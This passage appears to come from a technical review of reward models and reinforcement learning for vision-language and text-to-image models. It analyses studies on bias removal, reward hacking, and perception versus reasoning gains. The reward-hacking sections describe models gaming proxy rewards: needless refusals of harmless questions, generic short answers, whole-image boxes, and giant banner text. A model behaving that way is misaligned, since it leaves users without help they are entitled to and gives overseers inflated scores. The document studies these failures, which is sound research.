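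Kravets and colleagues also tested the features by editing them. Subtracting the "dog" direction from the patches that show a dog should remove the dog from the model's description, and adding the "cat" direction should replace it with a cat. Removal worked 35% better, and replacement 47% better, than the best methods based on vision features alone. These results are stronger evidence that the features are named correctly than a list of activating images. But VISTA trains a new projector, so its features describe the retrained model and may not describe the one an auditor wants to examine. VISTA also has no reward head. Adding one like SARM's would be a natural next step towards explaining rewards for images.

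### Removing a bias from the activations

Developers can also try to delete an unwanted preference without retraining the reward model. Fein and colleagues did this for the five text reward models in their audit. To find a direction for answer length, they averaged the final-layer activity for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the difference to a unit vector. They then removed this direction from the activity on new answers, as *Neutral Reward Filtering* does with demographic directions in image rewards. A strength setting controls whether the correction removes all or part of the component along the direction.

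This correction at least partly reduced preferences about length, hedged wording and the position of an answer. In best-of-64 selection, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The bias against hedged answers shrank in all five models, and position bias shrank in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within one percentage point of the original 70.1%.

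Full correction can also remove useful information. The researchers measured how well each reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) correlated with whether its chosen answer was right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for one built on Llama. In the Llama model, those directions seem to have carried information about correctness.

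Flattery was hard to correct. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they favoured a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the user suggested it. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular language models' styles as hard to correct, since it may come from many overlapping cues.

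If removing a direction changes the score, the score depended on that direction. The direction may still be mislabeled. For example, the longer answers used to find a length direction may also contain more explanation. If a correction fails, the bias may be mixed with useful signals, or a different set of examples might have found a better direction.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily a feature can be mislabeled. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from GRPO training, then looked for features that separated "good reasoning" from "bad reasoning".

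A selected group of features separated the two sets almost perfectly, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This score is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for tight, distant ones. With all 16,384 features, it was 0.005. The researchers chose the features because they separated these answers, then measured the separation on the same answers, which inflates the result. Features from an autoencoder trained on general text, with no exposure to the rewards, showed no such separation.

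The high-reward answers were also more complete and much longer, and 99% of them had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only an answer's length and whether it had a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer ranked a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that used the answer's words did so about 83% of the time, without access to the model's internal activity.

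Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is largely about completeness. Their controls show that something other than reasoning could explain it, but are weaker evidence that completeness is the cause. The word-based classifier did about as well after they removed the formatting and answer cues, so subject matter or difficulty may also contribute.

They leave causal tests to future work. One such test would vary reasoning and completeness separately. An auditor takes sound solutions and makes copies with an error in one step, copies without the final answer, and copies with both changes, keeping the length as constant as possible. Suppose a feature's average activity comes out like this:

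| | Final answer present | Final answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Error in one step | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the answer lowers the feature's activity by 0.6, while adding an error lowers it by only 0.1, so the feature mostly tracks completeness, regardless of its name.

The auditor should then suppress the feature while the model solves new problems. If the feature contributes to reasoning, accuracy should fall more than when the auditor suppresses other equally active features, even counting only the answers the model finishes. In a reward model such as SARM, the auditor can similarly check whether suppressing the feature narrows the score gap between sound and faulty solutions that both end with a final answer.

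An auditor can redraw a chart so that a step in the written solution becomes false, without changing the solution's wording, length or boxed answer. If the feature responds more to this change than to redrawing a bar that the solution doesn't use, the solution's completeness can't explain the difference.

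## When the reward rises and the answers get worse

If a reward favours answers that look finished, a model can raise its score by finishing every answer, even if its reasoning doesn't improve. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward (the score that training optimises) rises without an improvement in what people wanted. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in vision-language models of different sizes, using rewards of different quality.

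### A reward built to favour refusal

Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters were trained to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Each model first learned from 2,439 example answers through supervised fine-tuning, and was then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, 415 benign and 234 risky. The test used 320 other questions, about three quarters of them benign.

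The simplest of the three rewards, called outcome-only, depends mainly on the question's risk label and on whether the answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot".

| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately made this reward favour refusal. The model doesn't receive the risk label, so it has to estimate the risk. If it estimates the probability of risk as $p$, refusing earns $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ on average and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing pays better whenever $p$ is above one third, so the model should refuse some questions that it rates as probably harmless.

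The reward also doesn't measure the content of an answer. It subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 for answers longer than five words, so on a benign question any six words that aren't a refusal score 1.54, while a careful 60-word answer scores 1.00. GRPO enlarges such gaps when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four answers of each kind, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1. Training can therefore favour uninformative answers as well as refusals.

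The second reward, called answer-aware, halves the weight of the refuse-or-answer score, changes its values slightly, and adds a bonus for using words from a reference answer:

$$k = 3\sqrt{\frac{\text{reference words that appear in the answer}}{\text{all reference words}}}$$

An answer that covers 36% of the reference earns a word bonus of 1.8, and one that covers 4% earns 0.6. The new refuse-or-answer score would still favour refusal once $p$ exceeds 36%. So on clearly benign or clearly risky questions, the word bonus should account for most of any improvement over the outcome-only reward.

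### Four ways to count failures

The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family. It received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. In one test, it judged whether a single answer showed reward hacking, which included needless refusals, stock phrases and generic replies. In another, it gave each of two answers to the same question a score from 0 to 10. One answer came from the fine-tuned model and the other from the same model after reinforcement learning.

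Yao and colleagues turn these judgements into four measures. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of new answers that the judge calls hacking. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share, but only among questions where the new answer earns a higher reward than the old one. The Reward-Oracle Gap (ROG) is the average change in the judge's score, and the Worse Rate (WR) is the share of answers whose score fell. With $r$ for the reward and $s$ for the judge's score:

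$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}})$$

$$\text{ROG} = \text{mean}(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}), \qquad \text{WR} = P(s_{\text{after}} < s_{\text{before}})$$

Here are ten invented answers. None of the four measures uses the column for hacking before training, but it matters later.

| Question | Reward before → after | Judge's score before → after | Hacking before | Hacking after |
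|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 → 1.4 | 4 → 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 4 → 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 → 1.5 | 3 → 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 6 → 8 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.8 → 1.4 | 6 → 7 | No | No |
| 6 | 1.2 → 1.5 | 8 → 6 | No | No |
| 7 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 3 → 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 7 → 7 | No | No |
| 9 | 1.4 → 1.2 | 8 → 6 | No | No |
| 10 | 1.3 → 1.1 | 3 → 5 | Yes | No |

Four of the ten new answers count as hacking, so RHR is 40%. The reward rose for questions 1 to 6, and three of those six answers count as hacking, so NRFR is 50%. The changes in the judge's score add up to −3, so ROG is −0.3. Five scores fell, so WR is 50%.

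### Better rewards and bigger models

The table shows the Reward Hacking Rate on the 320 test questions. The last column is for a third reward, which adds a keyword check of the visual evidence.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | With keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

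Larger models hacked less under every reward. But under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were still worse than before, and its average score fell by 0.64 points, compared with 0.98 for the 2B model. Only 18.3% of the 32B model's answers counted as hacking, so at least a third of its answers got worse in some other way. The length penalty could explain this, because a shorter answer can lose useful detail without becoming a stock phrase. The Worse Rate counts a half-point drop the same as an eight-point drop.

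With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. But 26.4% of the 32B model's answers and 35% to 42% of the smaller models' answers got worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

These results depend heavily on one family of models. Qwen3.5-397B wrote both the fine-tuning examples and the reference answers, and the judge is also a Qwen model. The answer-aware reward favours answers that use the reference's words, and the judge is given the same reference, so some of the measured improvement may be imitation. However, needless refusals of harmless questions are easy to recognise, and the outcome-only reward was built to produce those failures. Having people label a sample would show how much the choice of judge matters.

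### Did training create the failures?

Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "actively creates" new failures. Their main evidence is that NRFR was higher than RHR for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards.

This shows where the reward gains are, but not when the failures began. In the invented table, NRFR is also higher than RHR, yet all four answers that fail after training also failed before it, and training fixed a fifth answer. To count new failures, the judge would have to label the earlier model's answers as well. Yao and colleagues report no hacking rate for those answers.

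The mix of questions could also raise NRFR. If the fine-tuned model already refuses most risky questions, its reward has little room to rise on them, and most of the gains will be on benign questions, where a refusal counts as hacking. NRFR could then exceed RHR even if training had created no failures.

The before-and-after scores are better evidence of harm. Each comparison starts from the same fine-tuned model, and the average fell under the outcome-only reward. The judge's prompt revealed which answer came from the trained model and always put it second, but the same prompt produced positive averages for the answer-aware reward, so this can't be the only reason for the fall. The scores therefore support the claim that training made answers worse on average under the outcome-only reward, but not under the answer-aware reward, where the average improved even though NRFR was also higher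 than RHR.

### Ambiguous questions and the choice of algorithm

Adding ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware one. Yao and colleagues blame the design of the reward rather than the difficulty of the questions.

Their explanation fits the outcome-only reward, which gives 2.0 for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it, even though the reference response is an answer with a safety note. It fits the answer-aware reward less well, which gives −0.2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering. The difficulty of the questions could account for the increase under that reward. The ambiguous questions were in both the training and test data, so the comparison can't show whether training on them or testing on them mattered. Taking the model trained on clear questions and testing it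 on the ambiguous ones would help to separate the two effects.

To compare algorithms, the researchers used an extreme reward that ignores both the image and the risk label. It gives 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for length. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at every size tested. The rate was 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

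Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But their comparison favours algorithms that learn slowly, because one that optimised the reward in their test perfectly would give the same refusal to every question. With the 2B model, GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO is less prone to reward hacking or just takes longer to start.

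### Rewards that check only part of an answer

Yao and colleagues also trained a model on questions about charts, with a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times. The gap is real, but the 4.7 depends on where the reward scale starts. A rise from 0.20 to 0.94 is a factor of 4.7. Adding 1 point to every reward would make the same improvement a factor of 1.6 without changing how GRPO trains the model.

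*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects other cases from the literature. Some models guess the answer from the wording and then describe things that aren't in the image. Others invent a calculation that happens to end in the right number, or pad their reasoning with repeated premises. A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't distinguish any of these from sound reasoning.

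Models that locate objects have exploited their rewards by drawing boxes around the whole image or shrinking them to a single pixel. A box around the whole image always earns the reward if the box only has to contain the object, and a well-placed pixel earns it if the box only has to lie inside the object. Dividing the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area they cover would give both tricks a low score. If the correct box fills 5% of the image, a box around the whole image scores 0.05.

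### Checking the visual evidence

The third reward in the experiments by Yao and colleagues was meant to make the models use the image. Qwen3.5-397B listed about 19 visible things for each training image, including objects, attributes and actions. The reward then compared the words of each answer with that list:

$$e = 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed words used}}{\text{all listed words}}}, \qquad h = 2 \times \frac{\text{words in neither the list nor the reference}}{\text{content words in the answer}}$$

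It added $0.5e - 0.8h$ to the answer-aware reward. If the list for the photograph of two horses includes "brown", "horses", "red" and "fence", the false caption "two red horses beside a brown fence" earns exactly as much as the true one, because it uses the same words. True details can lower the reward if the list omits them. An answer that uses 4 of 16 listed words gains 0.375, but it loses 0.4 if a quarter of its content words are unlisted.

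The keyword check led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward at all four model sizes, but each difference is small, between 7 and 11 answers out of 320. If the check had no effect, it would still look worse at all four sizes about one time in sixteen, or more often because the models share the same test questions. So there is good reason to think the check didn't help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

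On charts, the researchers replaced the keywords with a model judge that checked whether the answer's claims were grounded in the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. A judge that reads whole sentences should detect swapped colours. But the keyword check ran on safety questions and the model judge on charts, so the task changed along with the check. Qwen3-VL-235B also supplied the training reward and evaluated the results, so the trained model could have learned to satisfy that judge. A fair test would run both checks on both tasks and use a different evaluator.

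Developers use keyword checks in practice. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for the share of a teacher model's keywords that its image description contains. This reward has the same weakness with swapped colours, and the keyword reward itself doesn't penalise extra words.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, check meaning instead. They extract visual facts, such as the length of a line in a diagram, from a stronger model's correct solutions. A manual check found 96% of these facts accurate. During training, a language model checks whether each fact appears in the new answer, and the reward includes the share that do. This would catch a swapped colour, but this part of the reward doesn't penalise extra false claims. Perceval, from *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, is designed to catch such claims.

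Another approach replaces descriptions with short questions. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, give the model a checklist for each problem, with answers such as a number or a label that a program can verify. If the average score on the checklist is $\bar R$, the advantage of each reasoning answer becomes

$$A' = A \times \min(\bar R,\ 0.5)$$

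A problem counts one-fifth as much in training when the model gets 10% of the checklist right as when it gets 50% right. If the model gets every item wrong in all five attempts, training skips the reasoning step.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 40.1% before training, 44.2% after ordinary GRPO and 47.9% with the checklist. These accuracy results don't measure reward hacking directly. The checklist is also separate from the solution, so a model could read a diagram correctly in the checklist and still write something false about it in the solution.

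### Bigger letters, worse pictures

In one study of text-to-image training, people rather than a model judge measured the damage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev to write legible text in pictures, with a reward from text-recognition software. They compared Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, with their own method, GDRO. Then 21 people chose the best picture in each of 20 sets of four for text accuracy, match to the prompt and overall quality.

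| Generator | Text-recognition score | Votes for text | Votes for prompt match | Votes for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie between trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People almost never preferred the original generator's text, so training improved the text at first. But they mostly rated the trained versions' text as equal, so the rise from 0.87 to 0.95 made little difference that they could see. Over the same steps, Flow-GRPO's share of the quality votes fell by more than half.

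The pictures show how the reward caused this. The recognition software scored one picture only 0.50 out of 1, although its slanted lettering was correct. Flow-GRPO learned to make text large and upright, which the software reads easily, and the rest of the picture lost detail. In one example, a map became a giant banner.

Wang and colleagues also combine the recognition score with an automatic quality grade. This corrected score falls from 0.548 at step 160 to 0.481 at step 400, but the fall depends on the formula, which subtracts 3 from a grade that runs from 1 to 5 and so magnifies small differences in quality. If it subtracted 1, the score would rise between those steps. The votes are better evidence of the damage, although they come from only 20 sets of pictures and the researchers were promoting a rival method.

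*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With no penalty for drifting from the reference model, 600 steps of training raised the text score from 0.58 to 0.93. Meanwhile, the HPSv3 score, which training didn't use, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and the pictures became less varied. A run that added the penalty and also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation ended with an HPSv3 score of 9.89 but a text score of only 0.86.

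The penalty may only have slowed training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without a penalty show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. He et al. compare runs at equal reward, using a penalty that applies only to suspicious pictures, which rank much higher on text than on two other scorers. If a picture beats 90% of its batch on text but only 20% and 30% on the others, its suspicion score is 0.90 minus their average of 0.25, or 0.65. Penalising roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores gave a text score of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75. A run without any penalty reached the same text score, but its HPSv3 score was 8.32. The method also updates the reference model during training and rewards variety, so the selective penalty may not account for the whole difference.

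Rewards learned from human preferences fail differently. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), training with HPS v2 as the reward kept raising the score, but at around step 160 the pictures became garish and over-saturated. The paper attributes this to GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. When all the pictures in a group score almost the same, this turns tiny differences into strong training signals, much as it does with the length penalty on text answers.

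The same reward can make one generator's pictures more realistic and another's less so. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* used HPS as the reward to train two sizes of Janus-Pro, a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. GPT-4o graded the pictures from 0 to 1. Realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the 1-billion-parameter version but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the 7-billion one, while the aesthetic grade rose for both. The smaller model's pictures were less realistic to begin with, so it may have had more to gain from a reward for attractive pictures.

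HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of 202 pairs, each containing one picture with visible defects and one without. The researchers therefore added a second reward, from a vision-language model prompted to look for defects. With both rewards, the larger generator's realism grade rose to 0.66. Its aesthetic grade was 0.58, lower than the 0.65 it reached with HPS alone but above the 0.55 from before training.

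## Which visual abilities reward training improves

A reward can fail to improve an ability even when the model isn't hacking the reward. To solve a geometry problem, a vision-language model has to read the diagram and then reason about what it read. A reward for the final answer doesn't show which step failed, so training could improve one far more than the other. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately and found that training mostly improved the reasoning. If the reward causes this imbalance, examining a reward before training should help predict which visual abilities will improve.

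### Giving the model the true contents of the image

Wu and colleagues used two puzzles whose images can be written out exactly as text. In graph colouring, the image shows seven to nine points joined by lines, and the model must use as few colours as possible so that no two joined points share a colour. The text version lists the lines. In Sudoku, the image shows a partly filled grid of handwritten digits, and the text version is the same grid in text form. The model first transcribes the image and then solves the puzzle. Its perception accuracy is the share of images it transcribes without a mistake.

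Reasoning is harder to measure, because a model that misreads a puzzle goes on to solve the wrong one. Checking the solution against the model's own transcription doesn't fully fix this, since a model could do well by misreading hard puzzles as easy ones. The researchers therefore replace the model's transcription with the true contents $p^*$ and have it write the solution again:

$$r' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, p^*)$$

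Here $x$ is the original image and question, and $r'$ is the new solution. Reasoning accuracy is the share of new solutions that are correct. Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 puzzles unaided and 60 when given the true contents. Better reading alone would then fix 45 of its 85 failures.

The models were the 2-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which could do almost none of this before training. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 Sudoku examples raised reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points for Qwen and 44.8 for InternVL, but perception accuracy by only 9.8 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning started from fine-tuned models with about equal accuracy in perception and reasoning, and it again improved reasoning more than perception for both models on both puzzles.

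### Too few tokens, or the wrong reward?

In supervised fine-tuning, the likely cause is the length of the reasoning. The transcription makes up only 2.5% of the tokens in the Sudoku examples and 2.2% in graph colouring. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over all tokens, so the transcription has little influence. To test this, Wu and colleagues averaged the loss over each part separately and set the balance by hand:

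$$L_\lambda = \lambda\, \frac{L_p}{|p|} + (1-\lambda)\, \frac{L_r}{|r|}$$

$L_p$ and $L_r$ are the total losses on the transcription and the reasoning, and $|p|$ and $|r|$ are their lengths in tokens. Raising $\lambda$ improved perception but weakened reasoning, and the models solved the most puzzles at a moderate setting. The best of five settings beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.0 to 13.8 points. A method that sets the balance automatically during training did at least as well, gaining 10.0 to 18.2 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the best setting afterwards. Only the weighting changed between runs, so this is good evidence that token share limits perception in fine-tuning.

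The same remedy failed in reinforcement learning. For Qwen on graph colouring, giving the transcription a weight of 0.1 lowered perception accuracy from 22.6% to 15.4%, and a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 2.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that token share isn't the main cause here. However, the transcription was by then only 1.5% of the tokens, so a weight of 0.5 multiplied the training signal on each transcription token by about 33. That could disrupt training whatever the original cause was.

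They blame the reward instead. A model can read a puzzle perfectly and still get no reward because its reasoning fails. Suppose a model reads 60 of 100 puzzles correctly and reasons soundly on 20, and the two are independent. It gets the reward only when it does both, which happens on 12 puzzles. The reward then correlates at 0.74 with sound reasoning but only 0.30 with correct reading. In samples of 2,500 real answers, the correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 with reasoning and 0.34 to 0.43 with perception.

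These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers could judge the reasoning in each answer only against the model's own transcription. A misread Sudoku often has no valid solution, so the misreading makes the reasoning fail too, and part of the correlation with reasoning reflects perception. The gap also depends on which of the two the model gets right less often. If the model in the example read 20 puzzles correctly and reasoned soundly on 60, the two correlations would swap. Once reasoning has improved enough, a reward for the final answer should therefore become better at training perception. Measuring both correlations throughout training would test this.

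### Adding a reward for perception

A more direct test of the explanation is to reward correct reading as well:

$$R = \alpha\, a_p + (1-\alpha)\, a$$

where $a_p$ is 1 for a perfect transcription and $a$ is 1 for a correct final answer. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a model that reads the puzzle correctly but fails to solve it earns 0.5 instead of nothing. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the best of four non-zero values of $\alpha$.

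| | Graph colouring, Qwen | Graph colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Final-answer reward | 18.8 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| With perception reward | 22.4 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 38.6 |

Larger values of $\alpha$ tended to improve perception and weaken reasoning, as the explanation predicts. The effect on puzzles solved is less certain. With 500 test puzzles, a gain of 2.0 points is ten puzzles, and taking the best of four runs biases the comparison towards the new reward. Five repeats of one Sudoku setting averaged 54.7%, so a gain of about 4 points over the single run with the ordinary reward is more realistic than 6. For InternVL on Sudoku, even the best setting solved fewer puzzles than the ordinary reward.

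The benefits were smaller outside the puzzles. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on ordinary questions about images and used a larger model to judge whether Qwen's description was accurate and sufficient. This raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the maths benchmark MathVerse and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro, but made no difference on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucination.

### Can a correlation predict the gain?

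If a reward's weak correlation with perception explains weak perception gains, a developer could use that correlation to compare possible rewards before training. Wu and colleagues found that the correlation predicted the perception gain as they varied $\alpha$. This result is partly due to the setup, because raising $\alpha$ gives perception accuracy more weight in the reward.

Their comparison of substitute rewards is more informative, since real tasks rarely come with a true transcription. One substitute has the model answer again from its own description, without the image, and rewards the description if the new answer is right. Another has Gemini 3 Flash transcribe the image and compares its transcription with the model's. The table shows results for Qwen on graph colouring, with equal weight on the extra reward and the final answer.

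| Extra reward | Correlation with perception | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 0.35 | 22.6% | 31.0% | 18.8% |
| Model's own check | 0.32 | 21.8% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemini's transcription | 0.96 | 25.0% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| True transcription | 1.00 | 25.4% | 30.0% | 22.4% |

The order is as predicted, but the rewards fall into only two groups. The first two differ by four images in perception, and the last two by two images. The researchers measured two more rewards but didn't train a model on either. Training on them would have made a sharper test, because repeating the model's own check four times raised its correlation to 0.66, which predicts a middling gain, and CLIP similarity had a correlation of almost zero, which predicts none.

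The correlation is also measured on one set of answers, which training then changes. A judge's scores may track correctness at first but stop doing so once a model has been trained to raise them, as can happen with any proxy reward. The correlation is therefore most useful for ruling rewards out, because a reward that doesn't distinguish correct perception from incorrect before training is unlikely to improve it.

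Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tried instead to use a model's mistakes to predict its gains. To each question the model got wrong, they added an image description that a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6-Luna) had written without access to the question. The model's perceptual headroom is the share of mistakes this fixes. Its reasoning headroom is the share fixed when the stronger model answers from the weaker model's own description. If a model gets 100 questions wrong, and better descriptions fix 40 while better reasoning fixes 25, its perceptual headroom is 0.40 and its reasoning headroom is 0.25.

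Across 17 benchmarks and four models, the results broadly matched what the benchmarks were meant to test, though they varied by model. MathVista, a visual maths benchmark, was an exception. Better descriptions fixed 24% of the mistakes the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL made on it, and better reasoning fixed 9%. Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains on benchmarks where models had more room to improve in perception, which agrees with Wu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues present this as a trend across benchmarks, not a prediction for any single benchmark.

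Perceptual and reasoning headroom aren't fully comparable. A mistake counted as perceptual if the model got the question right in any of up to four attempts, using either stronger model's description, with or without the image. The reasoning test allowed two attempts and also checked that the stronger model could answer from the image. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses would therefore inflate perceptual headroom more.

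The same researchers tested Vision-SR1, a training method that uses the model's own check as a perception reward. Giving that reward more weight didn't consistently help more on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom. The low correlation that Wu and colleagues measured for this reward would explain that. But the reward still raised the average over seven benchmarks from 46.5 to 47.9 for the 2-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual detail, from 25.7% to 29.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues measured the correlation on coloured graphs, and it may not hold for photographs.

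Yang and colleagues argue that rewards affect a model's attention to the image only indirectly, by changing which words it writes. Their alternative trains the model to attend to the same parts of the image in the weaker answers of each GRPO group as in the best answer. This method gave the highest averages for both model sizes, 49.4 and 59.5. But on PerceptionBench, the larger model did better with the perception reward (29.1%) than with attention training (27.9%), so the results don't settle whether attention training is better than rewards. Each result comes from one random seed.

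### Does reinforcement learning improve sight?

The title of Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, seems to contradict all this. (An MLLM is a multimodal language model, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) Most of the experiments use DPO, which the researchers treat as a form of reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each model on 20,000 preference pairs, one to imitate the preferred answers and the other with DPO on both answers in each pair.

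DPO's lead over fine-tuning was larger on questions that depend on fine visual detail. With one of the vision encoders, DPO led by 4.2 points on questions about text and charts and by 2.4 on other strongly visual questions. On questions that depend more on knowledge, its lead was sometimes as small as 0.3 points. GRPO also beat fine-tuning when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with each method, by 4.3 points on text and charts and by 1.7 on knowledge.

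They then detached the vision encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier named the main object in 53.9% of photographs with the GRPO model's encoder and 52.0% with the fine-tuned model's. So GRPO training had changed the encoder itself, not just how the language model used it.

The two papers mostly measure different things. Wu and colleagues compare perception with reasoning under one training method, while Song and colleagues compare two training methods on similar tests. Suppose fine-tuning improves perception by 1 point and reasoning by 10, while reinforcement learning improves them by 4 and 15. Reinforcement learning would then improve perception more than fine-tuning does, while still improving reasoning more than perception. Transcribing a whole Sudoku grid is also a much stricter test than naming the main object in a photograph.

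The rewards also differ. In one published preference pair, one answer calls a pair of curtains floral and the other calls them white. Learning to prefer the right answer requires looking at the curtains, so the preference depends on perception far more directly than a reward for solving a puzzle does. If Wu and colleagues' explanation is right, such data should produce larger visual gains, though neither team measured that correlation. However, earlier tests of DPO without images suggest that many preference pairs don't need the image at all.

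Song and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unequal, because DPO learns from rejected answers that fine-tuning never receives. DPO's advantage over fine-tuning is also smaller than the gain from training the encoder with a language model at all. They trained one encoder, SigLIP 2, with a language model, ending in either fine-tuning or DPO, and then attached it to a new language model. The average benchmark score was 52.4 with the original encoder, 54.6 with the fine-tuning version, and 55.6 with the DPO version, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't require preference data.

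Reinforcement learning doesn't always beat fine-tuning. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with fine-tuning and with GRPO for the same number of updates, using three random seeds. On questions about videos of colliding objects, accuracy was 60.7% before training, 71.3% after fine-tuning and 67.4% after GRPO. GRPO also trailed on real videos, but mostly because the grading program couldn't read about 5% to 10% of the answers. When only readable answers were counted, the difference nearly disappeared.

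A better benchmark score may also come from using the same visual information more effectively. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied three families of models before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on visual maths and logic benchmarks rose at each stage, but the paper's measure of vision did not. After reinforcement learning, the words of the model's reasoning consistently attended more to the image in the middle and later layers. Moving those layers into the fine-tuned model carried over part of the gain, mainly in reasoning and in connecting that reasoning to the image. Freezing them during reinforcement learning removed most of the gain.

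Their vision measure counts a question only if the model gets it right with the image and wrong with a black one, which can hide real progress. If a model goes from 80 right answers to 84, but the number it also gets right with a black image goes from 20 to 30, its vision score falls from 60 to 54. This problem is realistic, since Sadhu and Cooper found in separate training runs that reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy without any video from 17.1% to 27.6%, while its accuracy with the video rose by less than 5 points.

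### When a model stops watching a video

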